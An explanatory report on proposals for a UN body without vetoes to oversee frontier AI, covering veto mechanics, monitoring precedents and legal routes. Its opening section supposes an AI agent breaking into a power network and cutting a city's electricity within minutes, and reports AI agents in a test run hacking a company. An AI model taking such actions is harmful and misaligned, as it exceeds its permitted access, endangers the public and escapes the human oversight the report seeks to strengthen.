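# A United Nations body without vetoes for AI systems that act at machine speed: how it could be designed and whether it could work

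## What the calls ask for and how the United Nations can act

No United Nations (UN) body has the job of inspecting, limiting or stopping an artificial intelligence (AI) system. During 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres, the leaders of 20 states and the heads of leading AI companies asked for international oversight of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A stronger demand than most of them made is for a body with a UN mandate that would make binding decisions about AI systems that act at machine speed, and in which no state would hold a veto.

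A veto is the power of one member to block a decision that the required majority supports. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) each have one. Machine speed means that software acts within seconds or minutes, too fast for people to approve each step. A binding decision creates a legal duty for states, while a recommendation can be ignored without breaking any law. The term "UN mandate" is less clear, and its meaning depends on which part of the UN gives the mandate.

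No official text or well-known proposal seems to ask for all four things at once. The formula combines demands that different people made separately, often with different institutions in mind.

### Who asked for what

The call for a UN role has the most official backing. Its main text is the Office of the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), dated 21 September. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They ask UN member states only to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI models cross certain capability thresholds. They wrote nothing about how the institution would vote, or whether anyone would have to obey its standards. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN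 call to rein in superintelligence race*, counted 22 countries behind the text, but the 22 signatories represent 20 states, because two are Finland's president and prime minister and one is the president of the European Commission. No permanent member of the Security Council was among those states when the text came out.

Guterres made a looser request at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, urging member states to start talks on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He wanted the framework ready within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He insisted that the UN has the legitimacy to lead, but conceded in the same conversation that the institutions of the 1940s, including the UN, are not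 adequately equipped.

The company heads took their case to the Security Council, the one UN organ where five states hold a veto. *Tech leaders to UN* (ABC News, 2026) reports that on 23 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments to agree on keeping AI from building biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common testing standards. Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke at the same meeting. In July he had proposed a US-led forum in a newspaper article that left out the UN. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) criticises that omission. So the companies want governments to agree on something, but it is not obvious that they want a UN body in particular.

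The demand for a body without vetoes comes from elsewhere. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, who signed the September call, had urged the abolition of the Security Council veto a year earlier, but he was criticising the Council in general (Common Dreams, 2025). The closest text to a proposal for a strong AI authority without vetoes is *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?*, in which the campaigner Guerreschi argued in 2024 that the veto had defeated the 1946 plans for international control of nuclear energy. Guerreschi's *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence, we Urgently Need a "Baruch Plan* proposes negotiating a treaty in an open assembly of governments, without the Council. Chesterman and Hall, who both worked on the UN's advisory body on AI, share the worry but take a more diplomatic approach. They want an independent international AI agency, and they write that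 the United States and China should not be able to hold the process hostage at the outset. They avoid the veto partly by asking for a less powerful agency, which would not license every model and could begin as a coalition of the willing without a treaty.

The demands for binding rules have come from campaigners. The Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) calls for an international agreement by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. The Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* proposes a UN framework convention (a treaty that sets general aims and leaves the details to later protocols) and a feasibility study of a UN agency. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, also wants binding laws, but he wants each country to pass its own. These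 would license AI companies, make their executives liable and exclude firms that fail to meet the requirements from the market.

Many people have warned about systems that act at machine speed, but hardly anyone has said what an international body should do about them within minutes. The most concrete suggestion in the autumn of 2026 was for national action. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed at the November summit that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency.

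### Three meanings of speed

Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself, gets into an electricity company's control network at 3:00 a.m. By 3:04 it has found a weakness, written code to exploit it and cut power to half a city. The engineer on call reads the first alert at 3:10. Nobody had a chance to approve or refuse any step, which is what machine speed means in the strict sense. Guterres told the Security Council in September 2025 that AI-enabled cyberattacks can disrupt critical infrastructure in minutes, according to the UN summary of the meeting. The UN's scientific experts worry that the scale and speed of AI agents are making human supervision nominal, as The Stack reported from Geneva. A real case came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI test run hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

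People also say "speed" when they mean the pace at which companies build new models. The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* reports that on 29 July 2026 more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", saying they "could be close to automating AI research". According to Fortune (2026), they fear AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control. They asked Washington to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down, but did not yet ask any company to do so. Change of this kind takes weeks or months, so a council of diplomats that met often and had good information from inside the laboratories could in principle keep up with it, which it could never do in the power station example.

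Guterres also wants a treaty to ban weapons that select and attack targets without human approval, which he calls killer robots. These weapons may well act fast, but he would object to a machine deciding whom to kill even if it acted slowly. The UN discusses them separately from its general talks on AI, which cover civilian uses only. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the group of government experts that discusses them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, Guterres pointed out that this separation is weak because the same models and chips serve both civilian and military purposes.

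The three meanings of "speed" require different measures. An agent loose in a network requires responses agreed in advance. Runaway development requires early warning and access to the companies, and autonomous weapons require a prohibition and a way to check compliance. A body that promised to handle "speed" without specifying which kind would probably be equipped to handle only the slowest.

### Which UN decisions bind

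The UN Charter, the treaty on which the organisation rests, creates six principal organs. Three of them matter here.

The General Assembly is the organ in which all 193 members sit, with one vote each. Ordinary questions need a simple majority of those voting and important ones two thirds. Nobody has a veto. On 25 November 2026 one of the Assembly's committees, in which every member also has a seat, approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the European Union had objected, and they could not stop it. But the draft would merely affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI, and it would oblige no government to do anything. (The 79 votes were also only 58 per cent of those cast for or against, so the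 same split would have sunk a question that needed two thirds.)

The General Assembly's resolutions generally only recommend action to states. The Assembly can make binding decisions on the UN's internal affairs, such as its budget and each member's share of it, and can set up new bodies and give them tasks. It could create a UN office for AI if a majority wished, but it could not give that office power over states, because the Assembly has no such power itself.

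The Security Council has fifteen members, five permanent and ten elected by the General Assembly for two-year terms. Under Article 25 of the Charter, all UN members agree to carry out its decisions, including members that had no part in making them. If the Council finds a threat to international peace, it can impose sanctions or authorise force. It can also make recommendations instead, and often does. A substantive decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can defeat it by voting against it.

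The Secretary-General heads the Secretariat, the UN's civil service. He can speak, convene meetings, propose texts and bring a danger to the Security Council's attention, but he cannot make rules for states. Guterres's call in Barbados for a framework was therefore a request.

The Security Council can bind states but is subject to a veto, while the General Assembly votes without a veto but can only make recommendations to them. Calls for a new AI body in effect ask for the Assembly's voting rules with the Council's legal force, a combination that no UN organ has over states. The UN's founders deliberately kept the two apart, because great powers will tolerate being outvoted when the result is only a recommendation.

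In law, a "UN mandate" can mean three things. The first is a resolution of the General Assembly, like the one that created the UN children's fund, UNICEF, in 1946. A body created this way gets legitimacy, staff and perhaps money, but states choose whether to cooperate with it. The second is a resolution of the Security Council, like the one that set up a criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in 1993 and obliged every state to cooperate with it. This kind of mandate has real force, but any permanent member can veto the resolution. The third is a treaty that states negotiate under UN auspices, with its own organisation to run it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear inspectorate, has its own statute and members, and an agreement links it to the UN. A treaty organisation can adopt any voting rule its founders choose and can take binding decisions, but the treaty binds only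 the states that join. According to The Stack, the UN usually hosts the negotiation, and each government then decides whether to ratify.

Only the treaty seems able to deliver both halves of the demand, and only among its members. President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for AI, in a speech that Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) covered. If the United States stayed outside, even a perfectly designed treaty would not bind the government with authority over OpenAI and Anthropic.

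Such a body would have to work through governments, because companies build frontier AI but UN decisions and treaties create duties for states. Even Security Council sanctions against a named firm work because national authorities freeze its accounts. Any international limit on a model therefore needs a law in the country where the company or its data centres are.

### What the UN has built so far

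The UN's work on AI began before 2026. *From AI to 'killer robots'*, from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), starts its timeline in 2017, when Guterres warned the General Assembly about AI. He recalls that only two other leaders used the words "artificial intelligence" that year.

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres formed a High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose members served in a personal capacity. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, appeared in 2024. The report's best-known finding is that seven countries belonged to all seven of the prominent AI initiatives it examined outside the UN, while 118 countries, most of them in the global South, belonged to none. The report recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. It also discussed an international AI agency, but only as an open question.

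The Global Digital Compact followed in September 2024. A year later Guterres, in *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting*, called it "the first universal agreement on AI governance". It is a set of political commitments, annexed to an Assembly resolution, that states do not ratify and courts cannot apply.

On 26 August 2025 the Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325, which put the advisers' two main ideas into effect. It created a scientific panel of 40 experts, which reports every year, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments with companies and civil society. Every member accepted the resolution. A few weeks later, Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) called the new arrangements a symbolic triumph but "mostly powerless". They excluded military AI and had no enforcement, and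 the secretariat seemed likely to depend on voluntary funding, some of it from technology firms.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026), it drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, a remarkable turnout, though short of the 193 nations Guterres told the hall were taking part. Guterres said later that 111 of the countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI before. The outcome was an 18-page summary by the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published on 8 September. In *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the Center on International Cooperation expects the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, to work towards "common understandings", which is a modest aim.

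None of these bodies can regulate. The Advisory Body could only give advice, and its work is over. The Compact has no legal force. Newswav's *UN clearing a path for AI governance* reproduces the UN's statement that the panel "will not set rules, enforce standards, or prescribe policy", and the Dialogue is a forum for discussion. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped to negotiate the panel and the Dialogue, told Stokel-Walker that governments can review the powers of these two bodies only in 2027 or 2028. Any member may propose a new resolution to the Assembly before then, but it would still be a recommendation.

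### The questions for a designer

A body that could do more would have to be new, or at least have a new legal basis. Each decision its designers make narrows their later choices.

1. How does the Security Council veto work in practice, and what has it done to the bodies that monitor states?
2. Which legal route can create the new body, and which routes have the existing proposals taken?
3. What voting rule stops a single state from blocking a decision? This includes the hidden veto, where a habit of deciding by consensus, or control over appointments or money, lets one state block a body that formally has no veto.
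4. Who examines the AI systems, and can any government or company instruct, remove or defund them?
5. What must a binding limit on deployment contain, if deployment includes use inside the company that built the system?
6. How does a body act within minutes when its members need days to meet?
7. How does it enforce a decision without the Security Council?
8. Which limits on themselves have great powers accepted in earlier negotiations, and which have they refused?
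9. Given where governments stood in late 2026, how much of this could they agree on?

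## How the Security Council veto works and what it has done to monitoring

On 30 October 2026 the Security Council voted on two rival drafts about the UN's peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara, and both failed. Eleven of the fifteen members backed the American draft (Moutawakil, 2026, *L'Assemblée générale de l'ONU se penche sur le veto russe*), but Russia's vote against was enough to defeat it. The Russian draft got three votes in favour, one against and eleven abstentions, so the United States did not need its veto to block it (Lederer, 2026, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*). The mission, which had monitored a ceasefire since 1991, lost its mandate the next day because the Council had not renewed it.

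### The voting rule

Both results follow from Article 27 of the UN Charter. A decision of substance needs nine votes, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members", as quoted in the United Nations' *Voting System*. The Council counts only a vote against as a veto and has never required all five permanent members to vote yes, as a literal reading would. The International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 1971. Resolution 2504, on aid to Syria, passed in 2020 with one permanent member in favour and the other four abstaining, which had happened only three times before, according to *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*. Abstaining lets a permanent member tolerate a measure without endorsing it. Russia did this with the Western Sahara mission in 2025, then vetoed the next renewal a year later.

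Procedural decisions, such as what to put on the agenda, also need nine votes, but the veto does not apply. In 2026 Russia and China tried to keep a report on Iran sanctions off the agenda and lost by 11 votes to 2, according to Particle.news' *UN Security Council Clears Debate on Iran Sanctions Panel After Procedural Vote*. Permanent members have sometimes vetoed the decision to treat a matter as procedural, which the UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) calls the "double veto". Normally, though, nine members could put a dangerous AI system on the Council's agenda over the objections of the country that built it, but they could not order that country to do anything.

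Article 27(3) also requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully, so that no member judges its own case. The requirement does not cover votes on sanctions or force. *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by the New York research group Security Council Report, counts eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951 and cites a scholar who found 16 breaches between 1952 and 1990. Members almost never follow the rule, though it is still in the Charter.

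### Who uses it

The table uses the count from *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026). That count leaves out two vetoes cast in private votes on choosing a Secretary-General.

| Permanent member | Vetoes from 1946 to 7 April 2026 | Of these, since 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 156 | 42 |
| United States | 94 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 |
| China | 22 | 19 |
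| France | 18 | 0 |

Russia and China both cast another veto in September 2026, over Iran, and Russia cast one more in October, over Western Sahara. These bring Russia's count to at least 158, China's to at least 23 and the overall total to at least 323.

The Soviet Union used 51 of its vetoes to keep new members out of the UN. The United States cast its first veto only in 1970 and has since used the veto mostly to protect Israel, as Security Council Report notes. France and the United Kingdom last used theirs in December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking a draft resolution condemning its invasion of Panama. Vetoes were rare in the 1990s but later became more common. Permanent members cast 47 between 2015 and 2024, compared with 36 in the previous 25 years. In 2024, vetoes blocked seven drafts, the most since 1986.

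These figures probably understate the veto's effect, because they cover only drafts that reached a vote. Sponsors often drop a draft when a permanent member makes clear it will vote no. Diplomats call this a pocket veto, and nobody has a reliable count of them.

### The case for and against

The main argument for the veto is that without it there would have been no UN. In the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, any member of the council could block action, and the United States never joined. The UN's founders gave the veto to only five states, partly to keep those states in the organization. Smaller countries fought the veto at the San Francisco conference in 1945. Tom Connally, a US senator, told them they could go home and say they had defeated it, but they would also have to say, "We tore up the Charter!" He then ripped up his copy of the draft.

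Defenders also say that the veto prevents wars. A Council that could order sanctions or military action against Russia or the United States might start the kind of conflict it exists to prevent, and it would need the great powers' soldiers to carry out the order. The sponsoring governments argued at San Francisco that permanent members could not be expected to accept such serious obligations through decisions they had opposed. Russia has also argued in the General Assembly that the veto forces Council members to compromise.

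Critics reply that the veto violates the equality of states and preserves the 1945 balance of power. Their more damaging complaint is that the veto, which was supposed to prevent a world war, has mostly served to protect the five permanent members' allies, often while large numbers of civilians were dying. Since 2011 Russia has vetoed 18 draft resolutions on the war in Syria, where it was allied with the government, and the United States has repeatedly vetoed calls for a ceasefire in Gaza.

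The defence of the veto seems strong for force and sanctions but much weaker for monitoring. The danger of war between great powers is a good reason to let a permanent member stop a military operation against itself, but hardly a reason to let it stop an inspector from writing a report. Reports sometimes lead to sanctions, but the permanent member could still veto the sanctions without being able to block the report.

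The same distinction would apply to an AI body. An order to shut down a data centre in California would be close to enforcement against a great power, and the United States would surely want to be able to block it. Publishing a model's safety test results is less intrusive, so the case for a veto over it is weak.

### Why the members cannot vote it away

Under Article 108, an amendment to the Charter needs the votes of two thirds of the General Assembly's members, currently 129 states. Two thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, must then ratify it through their own constitutional procedures, so each of the five can block an amendment that would abolish its veto.

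A permanent member that does not vote for a Charter amendment may still ratify it later. In 1963 the Assembly voted to enlarge the Council from eleven members to fifteen. Only one permanent member voted in favour, but all five had ratified the change by 1965. However, that amendment did not affect their veto, and it is hard to see why any of them would ratify one that weakened it.

Reformers have therefore asked the permanent members to restrain themselves. France and Mexico propose that permanent members agree not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity, and 107 states support the idea. A code of conduct with a similar aim has 130 supporters. The only permanent members that back the code are France and the United Kingdom, neither of which has used the veto since 1989. France is the only permanent member that backs the proposal with Mexico.

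### How an inquiry into chemical weapons ended

The Council usually gives its monitoring bodies a mandate with an expiry date. Renewing it takes a new resolution, so any of the five permanent members can close the body down by vetoing the renewal.

In August 2015 the Council unanimously created a joint inquiry of the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). OPCW inspectors in Syria could already establish whether a chemical attack had taken place. The new inquiry had the more sensitive job of naming the attackers.

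On 4 April 2017, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed more than 80 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. The inquiry was due to report on the attack in late October, and its mandate was due to end in mid-November. On 24 October, Russia vetoed an extension. Two days later, the investigators concluded that the Syrian government was responsible. Russia vetoed another extension on 16 November and, the next day, a Japanese draft that would have given the inquiry 30 more days, and the inquiry closed. The Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council*, the UN's list of vetoes, records all three.

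Russia said that the investigators had done poor work and had never visited Khan Shaykhun. They had stayed away for safety reasons, so the complaint had some substance, but it was an argument for better access, not for closing the inquiry. Russia's vetoes ended that inquiry, which the Security Council had set up to name those behind chemical attacks. In September 2017, a separate UN investigation, the Human Rights Council's Commission of Inquiry on Syria, had also blamed the Syrian air force for the Khan Shaykhun attack, and it continued its work.

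At a special session in June 2018, OPCW members then voted by 82 to 24 to let their own organisation's staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia voted against but could not block the decision, because no OPCW member has a veto and the 77 per cent in favour exceeded the required two thirds of votes cast. In its first report, published in April 2020, the team set up for this work held the Syrian air force responsible for three attacks in March 2017.

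This is the most encouraging precedent for a body without vetoes, but it depended on things that do not yet exist for AI. The OPCW already had a treaty, a budget, laboratories and inspectors, and Syria had joined it in 2013. Even so, almost two and a half years passed between the end of one inquiry and the first findings of the next. The new team could only name the attackers, and sanctions binding every UN member would still have needed the Security Council.

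### How the North Korea panel ended

The second case, which had a weaker outcome, began in 2009, when the Council responded to a North Korean nuclear test by setting up a panel of experts to report on breaches of its sanctions. It renewed the panel every year, and nationals of all five permanent members sat on it.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the panel's work began to concern Russia itself. According to *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* (Kenyon, 2026), the panel's last report ran to some 600 pages and confirmed that Russia had breached the sanctions several times in cooperation with North Korea. On 28 March 2024, the Council voted on extending the panel for another year. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained, and Russia, which had wanted the Council to put a time limit on the sanctions, vetoed the extension. The rules allowed Russia to do this even though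 it was under investigation, and the panel stopped work at the end of April.

In October 2024 eleven states, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, announced a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between Russia and North Korea. The team can collect and publish much of the evidence that the UN panel could, and no outsider can shut it down. But it has no UN mandate, and its other members are all American allies or close partners, so Russia and China can dismiss its reports as partisan. The UN panel's findings were harder to dismiss because Russian and Chinese experts had helped produce them.

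Russia repeated the method in September 2026, when it and China vetoed a one-year extension for the panel monitoring UN sanctions on Iran, which had come back into force in 2025. The vote was 11 to 2 with two abstentions (Lederer, 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*). Their motive may have been partly legal, because they hold that the sanctions lapsed in October 2025. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) sets out both this position and the Western one. The monitoring was in trouble even before the veto, because a dispute over who should lead the Iran sanctions committee had left the Council's committees without agreed leaders for eight months (Massoud, 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*).

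The North Korea sanctions remained in force after their monitoring ended because the sanctions have no expiry date. Russia cannot lift them alone, since that would take a resolution that the United States, France or the United Kingdom could veto. The veto therefore protects a measure unless it needs renewal, in which case a single permanent member can end it. Designers of an AI inspectorate could give it a permanent mandate, so that its opponents would need the votes to close it. This would make the inspectorate harder to create, because governments often agree to a monitoring body only if they know it will expire.

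### The odds with five vetoes

The Security Council can block many measures even if each of its five permanent members vetoes few. Suppose that each member vetoes a given measure with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that none of them vetoes it is (1 − *p*)⁵, so the chance of at least one veto is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵. That is 41 per cent if *p* is 0.1 and 67 per cent if *p* is 0.2.

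Even a small risk of a veto matters for a body that needs yearly renewal. If each of the five permanent members independently has a 1 per cent chance of vetoing the renewal in any year, the chance that a veto closes the body within ten renewals is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent.

In practice, the permanent members do not decide independently. Security Council Report found that China had cast all its vetoes since 2007 together with Russia, and China's two vetoes in 2026 were also cast with Russia. If the two states always voted together, there would in effect be four vetoes, and the chance of failure at *p* = 0.1 would fall from 41 to 34 per cent. If the three Western members also voted as a bloc, it would fall to 19 per cent.

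But alliances also give states more reasons to block. A permanent member will object to measures that do not affect it directly in order to protect an ally, as Russia did over Syria and the United States over Israel. With two blocs, the failure rate would return to 41 per cent if each blocked only 23 per cent of measures.

The assumption that matters most for AI is that all five permanent members have the same *p*. If the United States would block a measure against an American company with probability 0.9, and each of the other four would block it with probability 0.05, the average is 0.22. The simple formula then gives a 71 per cent chance of failure, but the actual chance is 92 per cent. The companies that build frontier AI are mostly in the United States and China, so a strong measure would usually affect one of the two states best placed to stop it.

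### What the General Assembly can do after a veto

The mildest response to a veto is a debate in the General Assembly. Resolution 76/262, which the Assembly adopted by consensus in April 2022, requires it to meet within ten working days of a veto, unless it is already discussing the matter in an emergency session. The United States, France and the United Kingdom were among the 83 sponsors. The resolution does not require the state that cast the veto to explain itself, but as of March 2026 every such state had chosen to speak.

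A debate makes a veto more embarrassing and may well discourage some vetoes. But the number of blocked drafts rose to seven in 2024, two years after the reform, which suggests that the effect is small. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports that after the Iran veto the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said such debates "cannot substitute for effective Security Council action". A meeting within ten working days is also of little use against an AI agent that can cause serious damage in four minutes.

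The Assembly can go further and recommend action. It adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution in 1950, when the Council was deadlocked over the Korean War. Under the resolution, when a veto stops the Council from dealing with a threat to peace, nine Council members can send the matter to an emergency session of the Assembly. That decision is procedural, so nobody can veto it. A majority of the Assembly can also call the session. The Assembly can then recommend collective measures, including armed force, by two thirds of those voting. The Council has used this procedure eight times, most recently over Ukraine in 2022, and the Assembly has used it five times. The Assembly has recommended help for a military operation only once, in Korea in 1951.

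A recommendation can still have results if willing states act on it. In November 2022 the Assembly recommended a register of the damage that Russia had caused in Ukraine, and six months later the Council of Europe, a separate organisation of European states, set one up. The Assembly could likewise recommend that states stop supplying chips to a dangerous AI project. Willing states would comply, but the state hosting the project could ignore the recommendation.

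The Assembly can also create its own monitoring bodies. In December 2016, after years of vetoes on Syria, it passed resolution 71/248 by 105 votes to 15, with 52 abstentions. The resolution set up an office, the IIIM, to collect and preserve evidence of the worst crimes committed in Syria since 2011 and to prepare files for prosecutors. Russia disputed the Assembly's right to create the office but could not block it. The IIIM cannot try anyone or force a government to admit its investigators, and donations funded it in its first years. It works because much of the evidence is outside Syria, with witnesses, refugees and other governments. Evidence about a frontier model is mostly on the computers of the company that built it, and a similar office would have no right to enter.

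Gaston (2026) argues in *Beyond the Veto* that the Assembly should now use its own powers to preserve functions like those of the Western Sahara mission, whose closure has left the ceasefire line without UN monitors. The Assembly probably has the legal power to do so, but peacekeepers need the consent of the government in control of the territory, and Morocco's royal palace has said that the conflict should no longer be on the Security Council's agenda.

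## Ways to create the body and the proposals that use them

The Security Council, the General Assembly or a treaty organisation linked to the UN could create a new AI body, or a smaller group of states could create one by signing a treaty outside the UN. The Charter's veto applies only in the Security Council, but founders who take another route can easily write a new veto into their rules.

| Route | What creates it | Votes needed | Where a veto can reach it | Whom it can bind | Time taken by comparable bodies |
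|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organ of the Security Council | Resolution under Article 29 of the Charter, usually with Chapter VII, on threats to peace | Nine of fifteen, with no permanent member against | Creation, renewal and later changes | All UN members | Yugoslavia tribunal: three months from the decision to the statute |
| Organ of the General Assembly | Resolution under Article 22 | Majority of those voting; two thirds for money | Nowhere | No state | UN Environment Programme: six months from conference to resolution |
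| Treaty organisation linked to the UN | Ratified treaty, then an agreement with the UN (under Articles 57 and 63 for specialised agencies) | Whatever the negotiators agree, then ratifications | Only where the treaty's own rules allow it | Its members | Nuclear agency: three years and eight months from speech to entry into force |
| Coalition treaty outside the UN | Treaty that the founders ratify | The founders' consent | Only where the treaty's own rules allow it | Its members | Mine Ban Treaty: 14 months to signature, 15 more to entry into force |

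These times cover only the legal steps, and useful work usually starts later. The Yugoslavia tribunal opened its first trial three years after the Council adopted its statute.

### The Security Council as lawmaker

The fastest way to place a duty on every government is a Security Council resolution that sets general rules, as a statute does. The Council usually responds to a particular crisis, for example with an arms embargo on one country. But on the evening of 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it passed Resolution 1373, which ordered all states to make the financing of terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them safe haven. The resolution named no country and set no end date. The Council adopted it unanimously in a meeting that lasted a few minutes. Many of the duties came from a 1999 treaty that only four states had ratified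 by then, and the resolution made them binding on all states.

Resolution 1540 followed on 28 April 2004, after about seven months of negotiation. It requires every state to use criminal law, secure storage and export controls to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups. India and several other governments objected that the Security Council's fifteen members should not make laws for all other states, but the Council again voted unanimously.

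A similar resolution on AI could order every state to license large training runs, or to make companies report serious incidents. If the permanent members agreed, diplomats could probably draft it in weeks. But the permanent members accepted the two earlier resolutions because those targeted private groups and did not restrict the members' own arsenals. Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". A company training a model in California with the American government's permission would fall outside that definition, so an AI resolution that copied it would cover rogue developers but not OpenAI.

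Even after the resolution passed, any permanent member could also veto each revision to it, and rules on AI need frequent revision because a limit that makes sense this year may be useless next year. Supervision is also weak, because both resolutions created committees of all fifteen Council members that decide by consensus, so even an elected member can block them. The committee for Resolution 1540 has an expiry date, currently in November 2032, although the duties under the resolution do not.

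However, a body set up by the Council can make its everyday decisions without a veto. In May 1991 the Council created the UN Compensation Commission to pay people, companies and governments for losses from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. The same fifteen states sat on its governing council, but they decided most questions with nine votes and no veto. The commission had paid out about 52 billion dollars by the time it finished in 2022. It is probably the closest the UN has come to a body that makes binding decisions without a veto. If an AI body were built this way, with no expiry date, the permanent members could veto only its creation. But it was easier for them to give up the veto in 1991, because the compensation came from Iraq's money.

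A committee that only gathers facts might avoid the veto even when the Council creates it. Article 29 is in the part of the Charter on procedure, where the veto does not apply. In September 1959 the Council used it to set up a subcommittee on the fighting in Laos, by ten votes to one. The Soviet Union insisted that its vote against was a veto, but the Council's president ruled that the question was procedural. The Council has not done this often, and a permanent member would surely argue that an inquiry into its AI companies was a matter of substance.

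### What the General Assembly could set up

Article 22 lets the General Assembly create whatever subsidiary organs it needs, and the Assembly can act quickly when most governments want the same thing. For example, it created the UN Environment Programme in December 1972, six months after the Stockholm conference proposed it.

Funding such a body is harder than creating it. Budget questions need two thirds of those voting, so a majority like November's 79 to 57 could create an AI office but not fund it from the UN's regular budget. The office would then depend on donations, and *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (Slodkowski, 2026) reports that Washington has slashed its UN funding.

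The most prominent proposal that could start in the Assembly is Guterres's multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. He raised it in his last annual address on 22 September 2026, repeated it in Barbados on 23 November, and took it to the Security Council the next day. According to allAfrica, he said in Barbados that the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot do this alone. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he added common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify risks when he spoke to the Council.

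In Barbados, the UN secretary-general asked for a "globally inclusive and principles-based" framework, as quoted in AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). "Principles-based" suggests something looser than a licensing system. So does his remark, reported in EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026), that national approaches may differ as long as countries use comparable evaluations and common terms. The name also suggests a looser system, because the AI Risk Management Framework that the American standards institute NIST published in 2023 is a voluntary guide for companies.

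Guterres has not said whether states should adopt the framework as a resolution or as a treaty, who the overseers would be, or how they would vote. He leaves office on 31 December, so his successor will have to find governments willing to settle these points.

An older proposal is more detailed about the work and just as vague about the voting. In September 2023 a New York ethics institute sent the UN's technology envoy a plan, Carnegie Council's *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance* (2023). Its centrepiece is a Global AI Observatory that would collect standardised reports on AI systems and update them as close to real time as possible. The observatory would keep four registries:

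- harmful incidents
- new and expected uses of AI
- the history of each system, including its tests and updates
- the origins of data, code and models

The third registry would let countries that cannot test a system themselves look up what happened where others had used it. The plan has a separate arm with "limited enforcement powers", which UN agencies such as the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO could develop together. Companies would supply tools and technical advice but have no final say over the rules.

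The observatory would not need a treaty. The plan would place it inside an existing neutral organisation so that work could begin while governments argued about anything bigger. A companion proposal by Geoff Mulgan and others is modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Its members would include governments, scientific bodies and universities, but only governments would decide policy. A veto would matter less because the observatory could not give orders. But the climate panel's member governments approve its summaries line by line by consensus, so a single government can weaken a sentence it dislikes. The Carnegie Council's plan openly leaves unanswered how its bodies would settle political and technical disagreements.

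### How the nuclear agency came about

Proposals for a stronger body usually point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that nuclear models dominate in proposals about catastrophic risk and international security. The critics Hatz cites object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies do much of the research, and that software is hard to detect. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where it shows that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The critics' objections are serious for inspections but matter less for how to found an agency.

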